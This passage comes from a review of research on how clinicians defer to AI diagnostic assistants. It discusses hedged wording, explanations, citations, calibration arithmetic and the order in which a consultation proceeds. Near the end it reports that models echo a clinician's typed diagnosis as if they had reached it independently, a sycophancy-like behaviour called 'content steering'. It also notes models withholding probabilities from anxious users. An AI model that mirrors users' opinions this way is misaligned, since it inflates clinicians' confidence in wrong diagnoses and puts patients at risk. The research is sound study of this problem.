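| Intention to use the system (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" significantly raised people's accuracy but significantly reduced their agreement with the system, their confidence in it and their intention to use it. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of these measures. Neither kind of hedge changed how able, honest or well-meaning people believed the system to be.

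Participants without the AI system performed best, partly because the study was designed so that the system was wrong half the time. First-person hedges raised the accuracy of participants who used the system to roughly what they could have reached by searching for themselves, but impersonal hedges did not.

#### Whether the first person matters

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones. They had reason to expect this, citing Oba and Berger's finding in marketing research that hedges such as "I feel like" persuade people more than "it feels like". But when Kim and colleagues compared their own two hedged groups directly, only the intention to use the system clearly differed. The differences in agreement and accuracy were not significant.

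Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a different picture. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, which was significant. In the first-person group it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not. An exploratory analysis split participants' accuracy by whether the system was right:

| Hedges used in the group | System's answer | Accuracy when the answer had no hedge | Accuracy when it had a hedge |
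|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made them warier of all the answers. Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only the answers they were attached to. A designer who wants a hedge to draw attention to particular answers might therefore prefer the impersonal form, although these differences could be due to chance.

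Hedging some answers does not seem to have made unhedged mistakes more believable. In the impersonal group, people accepted about 67% of unhedged wrong answers, the same share as in the group without hedges.

About 21% of participants who read "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who read impersonal hedges. The latter group more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question.

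#### What might differ for clinicians

Kim and colleagues did not ask participants for their own answer before showing them the system's, because they did not expect participants to have one. A clinician usually has a view of her patient, so she can rely on her own judgment when an assistant hedges. She may also be more used to hedged language and take less notice of it. The closest evidence from clinicians concerns confidence shown as numbers. In Rezaeian and colleagues' breast cancer experiment, the 28 healthcare professionals agreed less often with an aid that displayed low confidence, and took longer to decide. Hedged wording might have the same effect, but the size of the effect in laypeople does not reliably predict its size in physicians.

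Hedges may also prompt people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) reports a bigger difference. Participants opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that did not. The study had only six participants, who were answering quiz questions, so the result does little more than justify a larger one.

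### How models and physicians hedge

How often models hedge matters if clinicians expect an assistant to hedge as a colleague would. *The Clinical Fingerprint* (Ayadi, 2026) compared physicians' replies to 200 questions on a medical advice website with replies from three small language models. The physicians and a model with extra medical training each hedged in about 26% of their sentences, while Mistral-7B hedged in 37.6%.

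Ayadi also used software to score how certain the replies sounded and to count claims that contradicted the physician:

| Source of the reply | Certainty of wording (0–1) | Claims contradicting the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.75 | – |
| JSL-MedMNX-7B (medically trained) | 0.75 | 3.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 6.43% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 2.74% |

Llama-3.1 sounded almost as sure as a physician but contradicted the physicians more than twice as often as the other models did. The medically trained model sounded surest of the three and contradicted the physicians about as rarely as Mistral-7B, which sounded least sure. These figures do not support the inverse relationship between confidence and accuracy that Ayadi describes. A better reading is that a model's tone is a poor guide to its reliability. The comparison assumes that every physician was right, and larger models may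 behave differently.

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes from outpatient clinics in California with the final versions. The software had drafted the notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. Where clinicians reworded a draft, they added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed every hedge from 3,135. The number of hedging terms in the reworded passages rose from 6,990 to 10,381.

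This may mean clinicians found the drafts too certain, but the reworded passages also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45. Both versions had about three hedging terms per 100 words, so much of the increase in hedging may reflect added text. The individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more than any other substitution. The reverse change is not among the ten most common, so they made it at most 19 times. This suggests they preferred weaker wording, though only in a very small share of the notes.

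Training can also narrow the range of hedges a model uses. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) counted uses of 35 hedging terms in 276,778 chest X-ray reports by radiologists. The average was 0.56 per report, and the most common terms were "likely", "may" and "appears". Models trained to write such reports used a narrower hedging vocabulary. If a model uses "may" both for a finding that is nearly certain and for one that is barely possible, the reader cannot tell them apart. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models also change the stated uncertainty of a diagnosis when rewriting clinical text, even when instructed to preserve it.

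All these comparisons count or classify hedges, but none establishes whether the hedged claims were wrong more often than the others. A hedge can help only if hedged claims are more likely to be wrong.

### Informative hedges and blanket disclaimers

A hedge is informative if answers with it are wrong more often than answers without it. In the earlier example of 100 patients with chest pain, 21 of the 40 low-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 6 of the 60 high-confidence ones. If the assistant used "may" only in the low-confidence answers, the word would signal to the clinician that her risk of being misled was 53% instead of 10%.

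A blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information", appears on all 100 answers. It may make the clinician more careful in general, but it cannot help her decide which answers to check, and neither can the same percentage printed beside every answer.

Kim and colleagues' results for impersonal hedges can be used to estimate how much this matters. The table shows the share of questions people would get right if they responded to each hedge as the participants did:

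| Answers that carry the hedge | System right 50% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 88.6% |
| All | 65.6% | 79.6% |
| Only wrong ones | 71.4% | 90.1% |
| Only right ones | 58.0% | 78.1% |

Hedging every answer slightly improves people's accuracy when the system is wrong half the time, but lowers it by 9 percentage points when the system is right 90% of the time, because people then reject many more right answers than wrong ones. Hedging only the wrong answers helps in both cases, though no real assistant could identify its errors that reliably. The calculation assumes that people would keep responding to hedges in the same way, but they would probably come to ignore a hedge they saw on every answer.

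General warnings can help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, researchers told one group what percentage of an AI system's recommendations were wrong, told another what percentage were right, and told a third neither. According to the paper's full title, warning people about AI error reduced how much they took on the system's bias. A similar line in a hospital's software might make clinicians more careful at first, but the effect might fade because they would see it every day. The students in Skitka's flight simulator also knew that their aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong directives.

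Even when hedging varies from answer to answer, it may not match the chance of error. Zhou and colleagues cite clinicians who regard phrases such as "low suspicion" as partly legal protection. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study in which language models were less likely to put a probability into words when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected that the system hedged to avoid liability. A clinician who suspects this has little reason to check a hedged answer more closely than any other, so designers should test whether hedged answers are wrong more often.

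### Assertiveness, authority and warmth

An answer's tone can change while the probability it states stays the same. "This is probably a pulmonary embolism" will sound more authoritative after "On expert review" and warmer after "This is a difficult case, and you were right to ask", but the hedge "probably" is the same in both. To measure the effect of tone, an experiment has to change only the wording that sets the tone and keep the diagnosis, reasons and hedges the same.

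**Assertiveness.** Clinicians seem to defer to advice more readily when it is phrased as an instruction than as a description. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to call the police for a man in crisis, with advice from an AI system biased by race and religion. Without advice, the clinicians showed no significant bias against African-American or Muslim men. Participants' decisions became biased when the system told them what to do, but not when it only described the situation.

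This evidence is useful because the participants were clinicians and the wording changed what they did. But the instructions and descriptions differed in more than tone, because an instruction specifies an action that a description leaves to the reader. The experiment also tested whether clinicians resisted bad advice, and descriptive wording might equally lead them to overlook good advice.

*Personalized AI for Medical Diagnosis* (FMCalisto, 2023) reports that 52 clinicians compared a conventional breast imaging assistant with one that adapted its explanations and the assertiveness of its tone to their experience. The clinicians, especially the novices, were faster and more accurate with the adaptive version, and they trusted it more. Since the tone and the explanations changed together, the improvement may have come from the explanations alone.

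Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people's reliance on an AI system called ShapeBot varied with whether its advice began "ShapeBot thinks" or "ShapeBot knows", and with whether it referred to itself as "I" or "ShapeBot". Kim and colleagues caution that a first-person voice might strengthen an unjustified claim of certainty just as it strengthens a warning. A label naming the source of advice may matter less to physicians, since those in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study were no more accurate when they believed the advice came from a radiologist.

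**Warmth.** Ayadi cites a comparison by Ayers and colleagues in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to physicians' in 78.6% of cases and rated them higher for quality and empathy. The replies differed in content as well as warmth, so the advice may have been better, or a kind tone may have made it seem better. The evaluators also judged replies meant for patients and did not have to act on them. The result is therefore not evidence that a warm assistant makes clinicians defer more.

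Kim and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of wording best of these experiments, because it changed only the opening words, but no clinicians took part as such. The studies of assertiveness with clinicians changed something else along with the tone.

### Four ways to word one answer

A designer could have the assistant word its answer about the man with chest pain in any of these ways:

| Style | Answer |
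|---|---|
| Assertive | "This is a pulmonary embolism. Start blood thinners." |
| Blanket disclaimer | "This is a pulmonary embolism. Start blood thinners. AI can make mistakes, so use your clinical judgement." |
| Impersonal hedge | "It's not clear, but this seems to be a pulmonary embolism. Start blood thinners." |
| Hedge on the uncertain claim | "His fast pulse and swollen calf fit a pulmonary embolism, but pneumonia could also explain his symptoms. A CT scan of the lung arteries would show whether he has a clot. If he does, start blood thinners." |

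The assertive answer would probably produce the most deference. In Kim and colleagues' study, laypeople accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers shown without hedges, and the police experiment suggests that clinicians too are susceptible to direct instructions. If the man has an embolism, he gets treatment quickly, but if he has pneumonia, the clinician is more likely to give him a drug he does not need.

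The blanket disclaimer might make a clinician new to the assistant a little more careful. But it would give her no more reason to doubt this diagnosis than any other, and after a few weeks she might stop reading it.

The impersonal hedge should reduce deference whether or not the diagnosis is right, so it is worth using if the assistant hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. However, the clinician has to work out what is unclear, and the hedge fits poorly with an unqualified instruction to start treatment.

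The hedge on the uncertain claim is the most useful to the clinician because it names the competing diagnosis and a test that can tell the two diagnoses apart. She can order the test before deciding how much to trust the assistant. The evidence for this style is less direct than for the impersonal hedge, because Kim and colleagues hedged only whole answers. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, laypeople made no better decisions when a display marked uncertainty at each step of the reasoning, though those marks were scores and did not recommend a test.

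This style also depends most on the model, because an assistant that hedges about pneumonia when the real doubt concerns a heart attack would send the clinician to the wrong test. An experiment could test the four styles on clinicians, but it should also include an assertive answer that recommends the same scan as the last style. Otherwise, a better result for the last style might come from the scan rather than the hedge.

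## Explanations and citations that clinicians read as confidence

The last of the four answers about the man with chest pain gave his fast pulse and swollen calf as reasons for diagnosing a pulmonary embolism. Reasons like these make the diagnosis sound better founded than "pulmonary embolism" alone would, even without a percentage or a "probably". Reasons and sources, like percentages and hedges, can help a clinician choose when to defer only if they tend to look weaker when the answer is wrong.

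### How a true explanation can support a wrong answer

Suppose the man has pneumonia, and his calf is swollen from an old injury. An assistant that wrongly suggests pulmonary embolism can still support that diagnosis with true statements. His pulse is fast, his calf is swollen, and both can be signs of a clot. A clinician who checks each statement will find it true, but the explanation can still mislead by leaving out other findings, such as a fever that fits pneumonia better.

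In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined explanations of skin photographs by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The explanations rarely described signs that were absent from the picture, but they often relied on criteria that the lesion met only partly or unclearly. When a classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

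*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-ray analysis, assessed the correctness of the advice and of the explanation separately. Explanations full of errors made people do worse when the advice was right, and correct explanations misled people into agreeing with advice that was wrong. Designers therefore cannot make wrong advice safe just by ensuring that every statement in the explanation is true.

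People have some reason to treat a good explanation as evidence. Khanna and colleagues cite research by Graeber and colleagues in which hesitation and hedging in people's spoken explanations gave signs of how reliable the explanations were. But a language model can generate equally fluent reasons for a right answer and a wrong one.

Citations can persuade in the same way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random.

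### A model of how explanations persuade

Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation as a multiplier on the odds of the recommended option:

odds with explanation = odds without explanation × exp(*λ* × *q*)

Here *q* is how good the explanation seems to the clinician, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how strongly she responds to good explanations. The odds without an explanation come from Bayes' rule.

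In the earlier example, the clinician gave pulmonary embolism a 30% chance, and advice from an aid with 73% accuracy raised this to 82%, or odds of 4.6 to 1. If the explanation multiplies the odds by 1.5, they become 7 to 1 and her estimate rises to 87%, as if the aid were right 80% of the time instead of 73%. The increase is the same whether the patient has an embolism or pneumonia, because the multiplier depends only on how the explanation reads.

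Five extra points would rarely change her decision, but an explanation matters more when she has good reason to disagree with the aid. Suppose again that she had put pneumonia at 90% and an embolism at 5%. The aid's advice alone would leave pneumonia ahead, at 60% to 36%. An explanation with a multiplier of 1.5 would narrow the lead to 51% to 46%, and one with a multiplier of 1.7 would put the embolism slightly ahead.

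A clinician is sometimes right to trust an answer more because its explanation is convincing. If she found the explanations convincing for 90% of the aid's right answers and only 60% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation would be evidence that the answer was right, and the correct multiplier would be 1.5. Khanna and colleagues assume that explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, which makes the correct multiplier 1. A designer can test this assumption by asking clinicians to rate explanations of right and wrong answers without telling them which are which.

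### What explanations did to students' answers

Khanna and colleagues tested the model in their prescribing experiment by randomly assigning about half of the 257 medical students to see a paragraph of medical reasoning with GPT-4o's advice. The table shows the average probability that students finally gave to the right drug:

| Students and advice | No explanation | Explanation | Change (points) |
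|---|---|---|---|
| All students, advice right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| All students, advice wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |
| First choice wrong, advice right | 74.6% | 88.4% | +13.8 |
| First choice right, advice wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% | −14.4 |

The last two rows, like relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), cover the situations in which deference matters most. Explanations helped students abandon wrong choices but also led them to abandon right ones by almost the same amount. Wrong advice could mislead students even without an explanation, and those whose first choice was right ended up giving that drug only 35.7% after such advice.

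Explanations raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points because GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time. If these effects held for other aids, explanations would raise average accuracy for any aid that was right more than about 44% of the time. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy should therefore include them. The case against explanations is stronger where following wrong advice does much more harm than failing to follow correct advice.

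Students also behaved as if the advice were more accurate when it came with an explanation. The average accuracy implied by their behaviour rose from 84% to 88% when the advice was right and from 76% to 79% when it was wrong. These increases multiply the odds by roughly 1.4 and 1.2, so the 1.5 in the example is plausible. Students who received wrong advice also became more certain of their answers when it was explained.

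Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Their evidence is that explanations increased the shift towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong but only 2.3 when it was right. However, when the advice was right, students usually favoured the recommended drug already, which left less room to move. Multiplying the odds by 1.5, for example, raises an estimate of 70% by 8 points but one of 95% by less than 2. Explanations that were equally persuasive in both cases could therefore have produced this pattern.

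#### Adding probabilities to the explanation

A designer might hope that a visible probability would keep a fluent explanation in check. To test this, Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others two options with probabilities, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A". The results, again as the average probability given to the right drug, were:

| Advice | Single, no explanation | Single, explanation | Probabilities, no explanation | Probabilities, explanation |
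|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.0% | 95.6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| Wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| All | 68.1% | 72.1% | 67.7% | 70.4% |

When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 percentage points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues infer that showing uncertainty makes explanations more harmful. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, based on the published standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities were also more accurate without explanations, so their accuracy had further to fall. With explanations, they were still more accurate on wrong advice (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation (7.3%).

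Without explanations, probabilities made students less accurate when the advice was right and more accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so students' overall accuracy was almost the same with both formats.

The second option may explain much of this. The experiment's registration, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), describes the formats as "one suggestion" and "two suggestions". When the aid's first suggestion was wrong, its second might have been right, so students who saw both had more information. The experiment therefore changed the number of suggestions as well as how it presented uncertainty.

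Khanna and colleagues report that GPT-4o generated the advice, but they also don't say whether the percentages were its own ratings, token probabilities or something else. In their analysis, answers above the high-confidence threshold were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for all answers. If students saw the same confidence values, the percentages were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing a well-tested probability beside an explanation.

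#### Withholding some explanations

Khanna and colleagues recommend giving explanations only when the aid's confidence is high, or only to less able clinicians. They estimate that these policies would raise accuracy by 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone received explanations.

Those estimates appear to cover only the decisions in which the clinician would see an explanation. The confidence rule would provide one in 52% of cases, and the ability rule to half of the clinicians. Either policy would gain only about 2.3 points when averaged over all decisions. By the study's figures, average accuracy would be higher if everyone received explanations.

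### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations give clinicians an outside source to consult, rather than the assistant's own reasoning to judge. Chanda and colleagues tested the effect of sources with an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then chooses an answer based on those passages and lists the ones it used. CORA displayed the answer and the passages, but no written reasoning.

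The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and gave a final answer. Over the 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The totals conceal a large difference between answers with and without apparent support:

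| Physician's judgement of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support it.

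This difference does not show that the citations caused physicians to defer, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Each physician judged whether the citations were supportive after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found the answer convincing might have judged the passages more generously. The numbers are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for resistance to wrong answers with apparent support is wide, from 17% to 53%.

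#### Whether physicians were wrong to trust the citations

Apparent support was a useful sign that CORA was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. These figures imply that about 85% of its right answers and 46% of its wrong ones had apparent support, a ratio that would justify a multiplier of about 1.9 in the model above.

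When a citation seemed supportive, physicians would have been right more often if they had always switched to CORA's answer. In 144 of these cases, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was initially right. CORA was right in 121 of them, whereas the physicians ended with 101 right answers. Much of the fall in resistance from 92% to 35% may be a side effect of following a good but imperfect signal.

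Across all cases, RAIR and RSR add up to 129%, well above the 100% expected from random switching. In the experiments by Küper and colleagues and Hedman and colleagues, the totals were just under 100%. The physicians who used CORA were evidently better at choosing when to defer, and judging the sources may have helped. But the study had no group without citations, so we cannot tell how much the citations helped.

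The study may also overstate how well citations work in a clinic. The physicians had to judge every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. A busy clinician might see a numbered link, assume that it supports the answer and never open it. Chanda and colleagues also hid the names of the sources, so the results do not reflect any extra trust that clinicians might place in a respected guideline. And they used only the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient.

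Chanda and colleagues argue that no source can truly support a wrong answer. That assumes the exam's answer key is correct and agrees with current guidelines. If an answer in the key is out of date, a physician who follows a sound citation will count as over-reliant. Such errors would tend to be among the 23 cases with apparent support, where even a few would matter.

#### What a citation should show

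A cited passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the answer. For example, a guideline might list a swollen calf as a sign of pulmonary embolism, but this does not show that a particular man with chest pain has one. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. They also suggest warning the user when the search found little, and requiring an explicit check before a physician changes an answer.

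For the man with chest pain, the assistant could cite the guideline only for a narrower claim, such as "A swollen calf raises the suspicion of a clot." The diagnosis would then have no link beside it, and the clinician could see that it rests on the assistant's judgement. To test whether this helps, researchers would have to show clinicians the same right and wrong answers, each randomly paired with a source that supports the answer, a source that is only relevant to it, or no source.

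### Why physicians in one study seemed to resist

Xu and colleagues found no such susceptibility in primary care physicians. Their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared four displays of a classifier's prediction: with its confidence, with a heat map of the image, with similar images, and with an explanation by GPT-4V. All participants also answered without the aid's advice on the screen.

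In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. Their accuracy changed as follows when they had the aid's help:

| Display | Prediction right (points) | Prediction wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
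| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. The laypeople did not seem to judge the explanations on their merits. When the prediction was right but dermatologists rated its explanation as poor, a language-model explanation still helped people more than a heat map or similar images did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have given the explanations a confident tone, so some of the effect may have come from the tone rather than the reasons given.

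In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Wrong predictions changed the accuracy of their leading diagnosis by at most about two points with any display, and no change was statistically significant. The physicians gained least from language-model explanations (17.7 points) and most from the plain prediction (25.8 points), but that difference could be due to chance. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes clinical experience as a firewall against wrong advice.

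But without the aid, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Together, the 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If they would have been right on 11.5% of those cases unaided, only about 44 correct diagnoses were at risk, or about 11 for each display. With so few cases, a serious fall in RSR could easily go undetected.

Accuracy also does not show whether physicians adopted the wrong advice. If a patient had psoriasis, a physician who first suspected eczema and then switched to the aid's wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease would be wrong both times, so her deference would not change her measured accuracy.

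The physicians also failed to use much of the aid's correct advice. With the aid, their leading diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the aid was right in about 79% of cases. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were reluctant to rank any of the aid's suggestions first.

One result does favour giving physicians explanations. With language-model explanations, more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the aid). A physician whose confidence matches her accuracy can better judge when to ask for a second opinion.

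### Whether experience protects clinicians

MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes the skin study's lead author as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is plausible, because an experienced clinician can compare an explanation with what she already knows. But the laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so the difference between their results cannot establish the claim.

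Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. They found that the students relied on the aid more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They also classified more of the students as "deferential", by about seven percentage points after adjusting for other differences.

The label "deferential" is misleading because it applies to any participant who was never right when the aid was wrong, whether or not they adopted its answer. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and sees two or three wrong predictions has about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong without any advice. The label therefore partly measures weak diagnostic skill. This undermines the finding that deferential participants were less accurate beforehand, since less accurate people are more likely to get the label regardless of how they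 use the advice.

Other studies do not suggest that expertise reliably protects people from persuasive explanations or sources. The physicians who used CORA were tested in their own specialty, and nearly half had a decade or more of experience. They still gave up most of their right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

When the advice in the prescribing experiment was wrong, explanations hurt the strongest students most. The explanations reduced the probability students placed on the right drug from 25.5% to 15.5% among the quarter with the best initial answers, and from 9.2% to 6.6% among the quarter with the worst. The strongest students had more accuracy to lose, but they also lost a slightly larger share of it. Because all the participants were students, this is evidence about ability rather than years in practice.

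In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explained AI predictions than with predictions alone. The size of the gain was unrelated to experience among the 61 dermatologists whose experience the researchers could compare.

The low accuracy of the primary care physicians is a more likely reason than experience for the difference between the prescribing and skin studies, because harm is hard to detect when few answers are right to begin with. Experience does not explain the difference well, though it may make clinicians less ready to defer in general, as it did among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who saw advice without explanations.

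Researchers could test whether experience protects clinicians by giving students and experienced clinicians the same cases, choosing ones that each group gets right about half the time. They would record everyone's first answer and randomly add explanations to the advice. If experience does protect clinicians, explanations should reduce RSR less in the experienced group.

### Showing the explanation before or after the clinician's diagnosis

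Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half made their own diagnosis first and then saw the aid's prediction. The other half saw the prediction first, and later reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden.

Among physicians who received language-model explanations, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The article from Columbia treats this as a weak point in physicians' resistance. But the 153 physicians were divided among four displays and two orders, leaving about 19 in each group, so the difference is about four people. The difference also depends on the same misleading label.

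Neither physicians' nor laypeople's final accuracy differed significantly depending on whether they saw advice before or after making their own judgment. In Everett and colleagues' trial of a conversational assistant, physicians scored slightly higher when the assistant's advice came first. These results do not support requiring clinicians to always commit to a diagnosis before seeing advice.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend asking for the clinician's diagnosis first, so that she forms a view before the advice can influence it. They suggest that the aid then adapt its explanation, giving a short rationale in routine cases and showing similar cases or conflicting findings when her diagnosis differs from its own. If she has entered pneumonia for the man with chest pain and the aid suggests an embolism, the screen could show her which of his symptoms fit only one diagnosis and which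 fit both.

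## How deference changes over a consultation

A clinician consulting a conversational assistant can state her own view, question the assistant's answer, get a revised answer and ask for a summary to put in the patient's record. The assistant may sound more or less sure at each step, depending partly on what she writes.

Researchers have studied physicians at some of these steps: choosing who gives the first opinion, editing notes, and learning from patients' outcomes. For other steps, the evidence comes from tests of models alone. Everett and colleagues compared physicians' answers before and after a whole exchange with an assistant. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) simulated the clinician's messages. Neither study tracked a physician's deference turn by turn, so any account of how her belief changes between the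 first answer and the summary is inferred from how models behave.

### The first question

A clinician can start a consultation with only the facts of the case or include her own diagnosis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 physicians read the model's analysis before writing their own. Another 43 wrote theirs first and pasted it into the chat along with the case.

Scores were 85% with the model first and 82% with the physician first. This difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. The model alone averaged 87%. The order of advice also made no significant difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin study.

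The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, where physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That result is tentative because these parts were worth only 4 of the 19 points for each case, and the statistical test did not account for each physician answering several cases.

If the advantage is real, one explanation is that physicians rely more on advice they see before forming a view. That would have helped them in this trial because the model outperformed them. With a less accurate model, the same reliance could lower their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how order affects over-reliance.

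Another explanation is that the model had less to add once it had the physician's answers. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but did not do so reliably. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it had only the case, and 48% of the time when it also had the physician's answers. Complete overlap in next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

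Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases in which the clinician's ideas reappear in the model's output as if the model had reached them independently. It is related to sycophancy but harder to notice, because the output need not contain explicit agreement.

Researchers tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. Some versions differed only in how much reasoning the model generated before answering. After the models received an expert's analysis, the share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common with the expert rose from 66% to 94%. For next steps, it rose from 20% to 54%.

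Some of that overlap is useful. When the expert's list contained the right diagnosis, the models' own lists were 20 percentage points more likely to contain it, although copying alone could explain much of the gain. When the expert's list lacked the right diagnosis, the models' lists were 5 points less likely to contain it on average. GPT-4o's drop was 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

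### What agreement is worth

A clinician who tells the assistant her diagnosis should learn less from its agreement than one who doesn't. Suppose she has examined the 58-year-old man with chest pain and thinks there is a 60% chance that he has pneumonia. The rates in this example are invented.

First, suppose the assistant receives only the facts of the case. If he has pneumonia, it gives that diagnosis 73% of the time. If he has something else, it wrongly gives pneumonia 6.75% of the time, because its 27% of errors fall evenly on four wrong diagnoses. If its answer is pneumonia, her belief should rise to:

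0.60 × 0.73 ÷ (0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.0675) = 94%

Now suppose she mentions pneumonia in her question. The assistant agrees 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement should raise her belief only to:

0.60 × 0.90 ÷ (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60) = 69%

In 1,000 such consultations, the assistant that received the clinician's view would agree with her 780 times, including 240 when she was wrong. The assistant that received only the facts would agree with her 465 times, including 27 when she was wrong. The first assistant would probably seem more supportive, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right. Both assistants could write the same sentence, "Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis."

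The confidence percentage shown beside an answer may be too high when the model is repeating an opinion the clinician typed. Calibration tests can miss this error because they usually give the model the question without a user's opinion. Designers should therefore repeat the tests on the same cases with right and wrong opinions added.

When a model tends to agree with its user, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting its analysis before entering the clinician's. The software could also do this automatically by sending the facts of the case in a separate request, without the clinician's opinion. That should be more reliable than telling the model to ignore an opinion it has already received, which often failed in the trial.

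### The first answer

Early in a consultation, several diagnoses usually fit the facts, and a good first answer includes them all. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases in stages, from possible diagnoses through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models were better at naming the final diagnosis than at listing the possibilities.

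The models' failure rates on questions about possible diagnoses were often above 80%. But when given all the relevant information, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group whose researchers led the study.

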